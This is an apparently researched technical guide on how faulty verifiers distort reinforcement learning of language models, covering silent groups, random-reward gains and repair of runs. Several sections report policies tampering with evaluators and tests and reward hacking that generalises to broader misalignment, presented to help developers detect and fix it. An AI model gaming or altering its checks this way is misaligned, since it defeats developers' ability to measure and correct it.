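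None of this explains why only some models in Countdown-Code learned to tamper, or why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random errors but resisted tampering even after seeing examples of it. The models' existing tendencies must matter, but nobody has yet shown how to measure them in advance on a realistic task. Researchers also disagree about whether to accept more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. Gupta and Joshi note that some recommend this, while others recommend maximising $J$, which weights the two rates equally.

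### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A verifier that gives rewards at random has a $J$ of 0, so the policy should learn nothing from it. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

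Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping:** the original study argues that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style that resembles code, which happens to work well on these problems.
- **Contamination:** the model may have seen the test during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
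- **Model strength:** a third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a signal. They found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attribute them to how strong the model already is.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is unresolved. Contamination seems to best explain why the gains shrank on newer problems, but it doesn't explain how random rewards brought out what the model had memorised.

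A rise in a benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the verifier works. A developer should also train the same model on the same prompts with random rewards, keeping the number of steps and all other settings the same. By this comparison, correct verdicts would account for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained in the Qwen experiment. A second comparison run that rewards only the required format would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

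### Reward hacking beyond the training task

A policy that learns to cheat the verifier may also misbehave elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that reward hacking learned in production training can generalise into broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

This probably doesn't apply to every false positive. According to Zhang, the effect in the Anthropic study depended on the model learning behaviour that amounts to cheating. Writing a program with an accidental bug that passes three weak tests isn't cheating in that sense, though Zhang didn't test whether this difference matters. A developer who finds a policy altering its tests therefore has more reason to check the policy's behaviour on unrelated tasks than one who finds only buggy programs.

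### Watching for a growing gap

The training reward can rise while the policy gets worse. Moya and colleagues describe this with $p$, the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and $q$, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of outputs that are correct is $p(1-q)$, which falls whenever $q$ grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in $p$.

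A developer can detect such a fall by regularly scoring a sample of rollouts with a stricter verifier that doesn't affect the reward. Here is an invented example for a run on probability problems.

| Step | Training verifier accepts | Stricter verifier accepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 37% | 5 points |
| 200 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 300 | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
| 400 | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

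A steady gap, as in the first two rows, may only reflect a fixed difference between the verifiers. Zhang's inflated reward would have appeared as a steady gap. The jump at step 300 suggests that the policy is moving towards outputs that only the training verifier accepts. At step 400, the training reward is still rising, but the stricter verifier accepts fewer outputs than before. If the stricter verifier is right, $q$ has risen from 16% to 31%.

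A sample of 500 rollouts, each from a different prompt, is large enough. At that size, a gap of 5 points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a rise to 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The stricter verifier should not be part of the reward, because a policy trained on it could learn to exploit it too. It may also reject correct answers or miss the same errors as the training verifier, so people should read some of the outputs. The most useful ones to read are those that only the training verifier accepts and a random sample of those that both accept.

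Egashira and colleagues' results suggest watching for a phrase or way of answering that is quickly becoming more common among rewarded outputs. The developer can then compare how often the stricter verifier accepts outputs with and without it. A low acceptance rate for outputs that contain it is a bad sign. Simple statistics such as output length may not reveal the change. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, the policy listed more and more irrelevant features, but the number of words in its explanations stayed unremarkable.

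A drop in attempts at an exploit doesn't prove that training has eliminated it. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which early attempts to tamper with the evaluator failed and became rarer, but the tampering then returned and succeeded. This happened most readily when rewards for honest work were scarce.

### Stopping and repairing a run

If the gap keeps growing and the outputs confirm that the policy is exploiting the verifier, the developer should take these steps:

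1. Stop the run and keep its logs and checkpoints.
2. Find the cause and repair it. If the policy could edit the tests, for example, the developer should remove its access rather than penalise one particular edit.
3. Add the exploited outputs to the verifier's test cases and repeat the tests that it had to pass before training.
4. Re-score the stored rollouts with the repaired verifier to find when the exploit first began to spread.
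5. Restart from a checkpoint saved before that point, including the optimiser's saved state, which carries information from earlier updates.

When there are several bugs to repair, those that let through mistakes the policy makes on many different prompts should come first. This is a better guide than the number of wrong outputs each repair would block. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

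The evidence for restarting training instead of continuing with the repaired verifier is indirect but fairly strong. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and an exact one. When they used the exact verifier on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Zhang cites another study in which training with an accurate reward cut the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack.

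Restarting from the checkpoint also discards any real progress made after it. The developer can recover some of that progress by fine-tuning on good rollouts from the abandoned run, but only after filtering them with the repaired verifier. In Countdown-Code, a small share of tampered examples was enough to teach two models to tamper.

A verifier still needs monitoring after it is repaired. Gupta and Joshi describe a project that retrained a language-model judge to reject the meaningless answers it had been accepting. The retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but when the researchers searched for new answers of the same kind, the retrained judges still accepted 9% to 31% of them.

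## When almost every reward is zero or almost every reward is one

GRPO learns only from groups in which some rollouts earn the reward and others don't. When the average reward is close to 0 or 1, all the rollouts in most groups get the same reward, so most of the computing time produces no update. The tasks may be too hard or too easy, but a faulty verifier can produce the same average.

### How often a group is silent

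If each rollout for a prompt independently earns the reward with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is silent when all of them earn it or none does:

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that a rollout earns the reward | Silent, 8 rollouts | Silent, 16 rollouts | Silent, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
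| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 85.1% | 72.4% | 27.4% |

Mixed groups also differ in how much they change the model, because the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick averaged the update size over all the groups a prompt might produce, including those with identical rewards, which produce no update. They then calculated how large a group must be for this average to come close to that of a very large group.

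| Success rate | Group size for 90% of the full update | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

With the common group size of eight, a prompt that the model answers correctly 50% of the time gets 93% of the full update, while one it answers correctly 5% of the time gets only 54%.

Bay and Yearick applied the silent-group formula to 215,608 problems from Big-Math, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave almost the same result, 43%. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Some of these problems could still produce mixed rewards, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 27%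 chance of failing it 64 times in a row, so Bay and Yearick overstate the result when they describe these problems as silent at any group size.

The share can be higher in real training. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a GRPO run on MATH with eight rollouts per prompt and found that 58.8% of 16,882 recorded steps had no variation in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures combine all-wrong and all-correct groups, so the rise may not be the persistent failure they take it to be. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the silent share rose towards 100% because the policy was mastering its prompts. Developers should log the two kinds of silent group separately, since an increase in all-correct groups can be a sign of success.

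### Verifier errors at the two extremes

A low error rate can still produce mostly wrong rewards when correct answers are rare. Let $p$ now be the share of outputs that are truly correct, $a$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. Then

$$\text{wrong share of rewarded outputs} = \frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p) + (1-b)p}$$

$$\text{correct share of rejected outputs} = \frac{bp}{bp + (1-a)(1-p)}$$

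The table applies both formulas to a verifier that rewards 1% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Outputs that are truly correct | Rewarded outputs that are wrong | Rejected outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68% | less than 0.1% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | less than 0.1% | 49% |
| 98% | less than 0.1% | 71% |

In the first row, 50 of 10,000 outputs are correct. The verifier rewards about 48 of those and about 100 of the 9,950 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewards are mistakes. In the last row, the verifier rejects 490 of 9,800 correct outputs and 198 of 200 wrong ones. As a rough rule for hard tasks, at least half of the rewards are wrong once the false-positive rate reaches the true success rate.

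These errors also make groups look more informative than they are, so having fewer silent groups is not always an improvement. At 0.5% true success, an exact verifier would give mixed rewards in 3.9% of groups of eight, but this verifier gives them in 11.2%. Most of the extra groups contain one wrong answer with an advantage of +2.65. At 98% true success, the errors raise the share of mixed groups from 14.9% to 43.5%. When a group has only one rejected rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and is usually correct.

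The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster by prompt and by answer format. If a verifier can't parse a particular correct answer, it might reject that answer in every rollout. The group's rewards would then all be zero instead of mixed, and the group would provide no learning signal.

### Finding the cause of a reward near zero

The log usually contains enough information to tell the likely causes apart, and it makes sense to start with those that can be checked without new rollouts. The following invented count covers 1,000 rollouts on probability problems with an average reward of 2%.

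| Outcome in the log | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Truncated | 300 |
| No marker | 550 |
| Malformed or conflicting answers | 50 |
| Parsed and rejected | 80 |
| Parsed and rewarded | 20 |

Only 100 outputs reached the comparison, and 20 of them passed. If the other 900 were equally accurate, fixing the format and the length limit would raise the average reward from 2% to 20%. For prompts at those rates, the share of groups of eight in which every output gets the same reward would fall from 85% to 17%. This estimate may be optimistic, because the policy might have finished and boxed its answers mostly on easy problems. Re-scoring the unmarked outputs with a lenient parser and reading a sample would help check it.

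If most outputs parse but still fail, the developer should check the tests and reference answers next. Running each reference answer through its own verifier will expose a broken test but not a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, many rollouts in the log often agree on an answer that the verifier rejects. If seven of the eight dice rollouts box 3/4 and all get 0, somebody should check the key, although the model may just be repeating the same misconception.

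On tasks with tools, rewards may be zero because the environment never worked. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a running log of attempts to repeat published training runs, reports that 138 of 2,492 terminal tasks (5.5%) failed to build, for reasons such as a network proxy or a missing program. Those tasks were removed. If the failed builds had been scored as 0, the tasks would have looked impossibly hard.

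Measuring real difficulty takes many rollouts, so it is worth doing only after these checks. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is too hard, because a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 512 rollouts per problem to find the problems in MATH that gave a small model no learning signal. With no successes in 512 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.6%. Sampling can stop as soon as a few successes appear, so only the hardest problems need all 512 rollouts.

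Somebody should read those few successes, because at such low rates many may be undeserved. The same researchers examined hard problems that had harmed training and found that rewards often came from shortcuts or faults in the verifier. For one geometry problem, the model wrote `\boxed{40}` with no reasoning, and the answer happened to match.

### Finding the cause of a reward near one

When almost every reward is one, the first thing to rule out is a loose verifier. The developer can re-score the stored rollouts with a stricter verifier and test the original on deliberately wrong answers and empty outputs. If the reward falls well below 1 under the stricter verifier, the outputs whose scores changed will show which rule was too loose.

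Even if the answers really match the references, the policy may have obtained them without solving the problems. One test is to remove information that a solution needs. If the policy still answers 3/4 when the prompt no longer mentions dice, it has memorised or guessed the answer. Another test is to change the problem so that the answer changes, for example by using five-sided dice. A policy that has only learned to write 3/4 will then fail. An agent's log of tool calls may also show it reading a solution file or finding the answer online.

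If rewards stay high under these tests on new problems, that is good evidence that the model has mastered the task. The remaining rejections are still worth checking. In the 98% example above, most of the rejected outputs were correct, so they would be a poor guide to which problems are hard.

### When the reward stops rising below one

A verifier's mistakes also put a ceiling on the average reward. Suppose a share $d$ of the tasks can never earn a reward, because their tests or references are broken, and the verifier rejects a share $b$ of correct outputs on the rest. A policy that solved everything would then have an average reward of

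$$(1-d)(1-b)$$

If 5.5% of tasks are broken and the verifier rejects 5% of correct outputs on the others, a policy that solves every working task will be rewarded on about 89.8% of all tasks. It can raise this ceiling by learning which answer formats the verifier accepts, but it can't earn reward on the broken tasks. Training near the ceiling still penalises correct outputs, so more steps may teach the policy little besides formatting.

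The policy can also produce the same curve. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model on equal numbers of easy and hard puzzles, and its reward levelled off at about 0.5 because it had learned to solve the easy puzzles but none of the hard ones. A breakdown by task wouldn't distinguish this from a verifier that rejected every correct answer on half of the tasks, since in both cases the reward would be near 1 on one half and near 0 on the other.

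Hand labels show whether the verifier or the policy is limiting the reward. The developer can take rejected outputs from late in the run, one per prompt, and count how many are correct. If most are correct, the verifier is the limit, and if hardly any are, the policy is. To detect a plateau caused by exploitable errors, the developer also needs to label a sample of accepted outputs, because in that case the reward is high but the policy's true accuracy has stopped rising.

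Some faults affect neither the parser nor the comparison. In one run in *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, the inference program didn't stop at the closing answer tag, so the policy kept writing and the software trained it on the extra text. Nothing obviously crashed and the reward curve rose, but this was "the kind of bug that quietly caps a curve", according to the log. Setting the closing tag as a stop string fixed it.

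### What the remedies cost

Every remedy for groups that give no learning signal depends on the checker's verdicts being right. If they are wrong, the remedy may raise the reward or restore the signal without fixing the fault that made them wrong.

| Remedy | Main cost | Fault it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up | Correct example solutions | A parser that demands an odd format |
| Easier tasks | Rollouts on tasks of little interest | Broken hard tasks, behind a rising average |
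| Hints | Writing them and later withdrawing them | A policy that still fails without help |
| Partial credit | Designing and testing the parts | No complete solutions, behind a rising score |
| Larger groups | More rollouts per prompt | False positives that look like first successes |
| Discarding silent groups | Extra rollouts to refill the batch | Tasks whose verdict is always the same |
| Updating on silent groups | A less reliable signal | Correct answers that the verifier always rejects |
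| Retiring solved tasks | Occasional re-testing | A loose verifier or a leaked answer |

### Warm-up for a format the policy doesn't know

When most episodes in the log are parse failures, a little supervised fine-tuning can be enough. Hugging Face's *Collecting rollouts with OpenEnv for supervised training* demonstrates this on sums of two or three two-digit numbers, which the model has to answer through a tool call. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, attempts 300 problems, and about 270 of the attempts earn the environment's reward for a correct answer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on those correct attempts takes around five minutes on one GPU.

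| | Before warm-up | After warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | about 0% | about 68% |
| Correct answers | about 4% | about 68% |
| Silent groups of eight, if every problem had this success rate | 72% | 5% |

The first two rows come from a tutorial's test on 50 problems, so they are rough estimates. They also don't show that Qwen3-1.7B was bad at addition, because the prompt told the model to use a tool called `answer` without showing what a call looks like, and the limit of 64 new tokens may have cut off some answers. Adding an example to the prompt and raising the limit would be worth trying before any fine-tuning.

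Because the verifier also selects the training examples, its faults affect what the policy learns during warm-up. A parser that rejected correct answers containing a space would select only examples whose answers have no spaces. The policy would learn to answer without spaces and its reward would rise, so nobody would have a reason to look for the bug.

Teacher solutions can also help with hard problems. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a supervised loss on a teacher's correct solutions, but only for prompts where every rollout was wrong. Results for such methods are mixed. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared ReLIFT, which alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on teacher solutions to the hardest questions, with RL-ZVP, which uses no teacher. On a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, ReLIFT did better on images (46.9 against 45.8) but worse on text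 (28.1 against 29.0) and video (49.6 against 50.7).

### Easier tasks and hints

Prakash and Buvanesh ruled out supervised examples to see what else could start learning when every reward is zero. Their task uses a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each spreading from a central node. The model receives a list of connections and must write the whole path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path.

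Four training methods, including two that reward individual reasoning steps and one that encourages at least one success among several attempts, all ended with no successes. But all four worked on a small graph with three branches, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time.

The step rewards failed because no continuation ever succeeded, so every step got 0. VinePPO, one of the step-reward methods, continues the solution several times from before and after each step, and rewards the step if it raised the share of successful continuations. The researchers gave the other step-reward method stronger models to write the continuations, with success rates of about 65% and 85% on the hard graphs. This produced nonzero step rewards about half of the time, but the policy still didn't learn and often repeated characters until it ran out of space. Partial credit doesn't fix zero rewards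 in general, though it can help when it measures something the policy sometimes achieves, as in the program proofs that Ma and colleagues scored by the share of statements proved.

Adding easier graphs did work, with the ordinary reward and an unchanged algorithm, as long as the easier graphs taught a relevant skill.

| Graphs mixed equally with the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
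| 5 branches of 5 nodes | learned |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | not learned |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | not learned |
| All three kinds | learned |

The model learned to check two branches and then answer when the graphs had two branches, and to look up a single connection when the branches had two nodes. Neither habit is enough for the hard graphs. Because it is hard to predict which easy tasks will transfer, Prakash and Buvanesh suggest including tasks of every available difficulty. They tested only one kind of puzzle and one small model, so their results are weak evidence about mathematics or programming.

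*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives some reason for caution with hard mathematics problems. The researchers divided the training problems by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set. They also trained separate copies of a model on one problem each, using ten problems from each difficulty level. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems, but many of the hard ones lowered it sharply, sometimes below the untrained model's.

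In both studies, hard tasks alone were poor training material. The studies differ on whether to keep hard tasks in a mixture, possibly because undeserved rewards are easier to earn on some tasks than on others. A policy is unlikely to guess a ten-node path, but it can reach a correct numerical answer such as 40 through bad reasoning. A developer could reasonably leave out problems the policy never solves, retest them as it improves, and read the first few successful responses before adding them back.

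Hints make a hard task easier without replacing it. For the dice problem, a hint might say that a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. If this raised the success rate from 1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight in which every attempt gets the same reward would fall from 92% to 17%. The hint mustn't give too much away. If it includes the fact that an odd product has probability 1/4, the policy only has to subtract that from 1. The policy may also come to depend on the hint, so the developer has to measure accuracy without it and eventually remove it. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* similarly puts a teacher's help in the prompt instead of training the policy to imitate the teacher.

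A related approach from the sample-difficulty researchers rewrites hard problems to require backward reasoning. A backward version of the dice problem might give the probability, 16/25, and ask how many sides each die has. The rewritten problem needs a new reference answer and might have more than one solution, so it has to go through the same checks as any other task.

### Sampling more and discarding silent groups

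Larger groups are less likely to contain only identical rewards, and they help most with prompts that the policy solves occasionally. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, a developer would need 230 rollouts to have a 90% chance of getting both a success and a failure in the group. No number of rollouts would help with an impossible prompt.

Sampling extra rollouts only where they are needed saves compute. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AERO that starts with eight rollouts per problem. If all eight fail, it samples two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. It also drops many of the surplus wrong rollouts before the update. The paper compares AERO with GRPO and DAPO, giving each method a budget of 16 rollouts per problem.

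| | GRPO | DAPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with no correct rollout, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 33.6% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| Minutes per step, same model | 34.3 | 26.1 | 19.1 |
| Average accuracy, same model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| Average accuracy, 7-billion-parameter model | 46.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |

Updating on about 4.6 rollouts per problem instead of 16 saved a lot of time. For the smaller model, the differences in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance. Giving GRPO eight rollouts per problem instead saved less time and lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 32.1%.

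Stopping at the first success makes the verifier's false positives more dangerous. If the true success rate is 0.5% and the verifier has the error rates used earlier, two thirds of these first successes would be wrong answers. AERO then keeps one rewarded rollout and one rejected one. Bay and Yearick's formula gives that update a size of 0.5, about twice the 0.24 for one success in an ordinary group of 16.

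*DAPO* popularized a different response, dynamic sampling, in March 2025. It discards silent groups and samples new prompts until every group in the batch is mixed. If a share $s$ of groups is silent, this takes $1/(1-s)$ times as many rollouts, or about 1.8 times for Big-Math's 44%. For prompts with a 1% success rate, it takes 13 times as many. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which followed 6,000 prompts as they became easier, dynamic sampling learned fastest but needed 3.5 times the rollouts.

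Discarding groups whose rewards are all the same can almost completely hide a broken verifier. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have broken tests that always give 0, and the policy solves the other 70 half of the time. The average reward is 35% over all groups but about 50% over those that remain, so a developer who logs only the remaining groups sees a run that looks healthy. The log should therefore include every discarded group, and somebody should regularly read a few from tasks whose groups never contain both rewards.

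Later methods try to avoid generating the wasted rollouts. GRESO, as Yu and colleagues describe it, uses each prompt's reward history to predict which groups will be silent and skips them. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the history to adjust the sampling temperature so that prompts that have gone silent produce more varied attempts. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, propose off-policy training, or learning from rollouts that the current policy didn't produce. If a method relies on reward history, that history should be cleared after a verifier repair. Otherwise the method may keep skipping a task because of zeros the old bug produced.

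### Giving silent groups an update

Some researchers argue that discarding these groups wastes information, since the verifier's results still show whether the answers were right. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-ZVP in *No Prompt Left Behind*. It gives the tokens in a silent group advantages based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about each one. They report accuracy gains of up to 8.61 points over GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks, and better results than methods that filter out silent prompts.

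*Beyond Entropy* (2026) points out that an uncertain token isn't necessarily important or correct, and replaces entropy with a signal meant to track whether each token is likely to be correct. When both methods trained only on silent groups, the replacement did 3.2% better on average. Neither signal comes from the verifier, so both can be wrong about which tokens mattered.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, look for differences among wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on the same 1,024 problems and found that failed attempts at problems the model was about to solve showed more uncertainty near the beginning. Their method, NAPO, penalises failures with this early uncertainty more than other failures, on the theory that the policy is easier to redirect where it is uncertain. With NAPO, the model solved three more of the 30 AIME 2024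 problems at least once in 256 attempts, a gain of 10 percentage points.

Chance may explain many of the jumps from unsolved to solved. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. In one continuation of the training run, an average of 120 training problems changed from unsolved to solved, but 116 changed from solved to unsolved. A problem with a success rate of around 1% would switch back and forth even if the model learned nothing.

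AERO's treatment of the groups that remain silent is simpler. It replaces the group's average reward with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1:

$$\tilde{u} = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

Here $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ rollouts. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1, so every rollout's reward is below it and every advantage is negative. After eight successes the estimate is 0.9, and every advantage is positive. In a separate test, adding this estimate to GRPO raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2%. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also gives more weight to prompts with few or no successes, and reports that this particularly helps training from scratch.

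All of these methods depend more on the verifier than GRPO does. Suppose all eight dice rollouts write 75% and the verifier wrongly rejects the percent sign. Under GRPO, identical rewards give every rollout zero advantage, so the error does no harm. With AERO's estimate, all eight correct solutions become less likely, and if a loose parser accepts eight wrong answers, all eight become more likely. Before turning on such a method, a developer should hand-label a sample of outputs from groups with identical rewards, because the usual tests on mixed groups could miss a fault that affects every rollout for a prompt.

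### Retiring solved tasks

Removing a task that the policy always solves saves time, because the policy learns nothing from its rollouts. One group of all-correct rollouts isn't enough evidence to remove a task, since a policy with a 90% success rate gets eight out of eight 43% of the time. After 64 successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 4.6%. Most of those 64 attempts can come from the training log, if they are recent enough to reflect the current policy.

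Tasks that the policy usually solves are still worth keeping. Easy problems improved the mixture in the sample-difficulty experiments, and Zhang, Han and colleagues found that discarding correct rollouts from problems with high success rates lowered accuracy and saved almost no time. The policy can also forget a skill once training stops rewarding it, so retired tasks should occasionally be run again as a test and scored with the strict verifier. A person should read some of the passing rollouts, because tasks with a leaked answer or a loose check are among the first that a policy appears to master.
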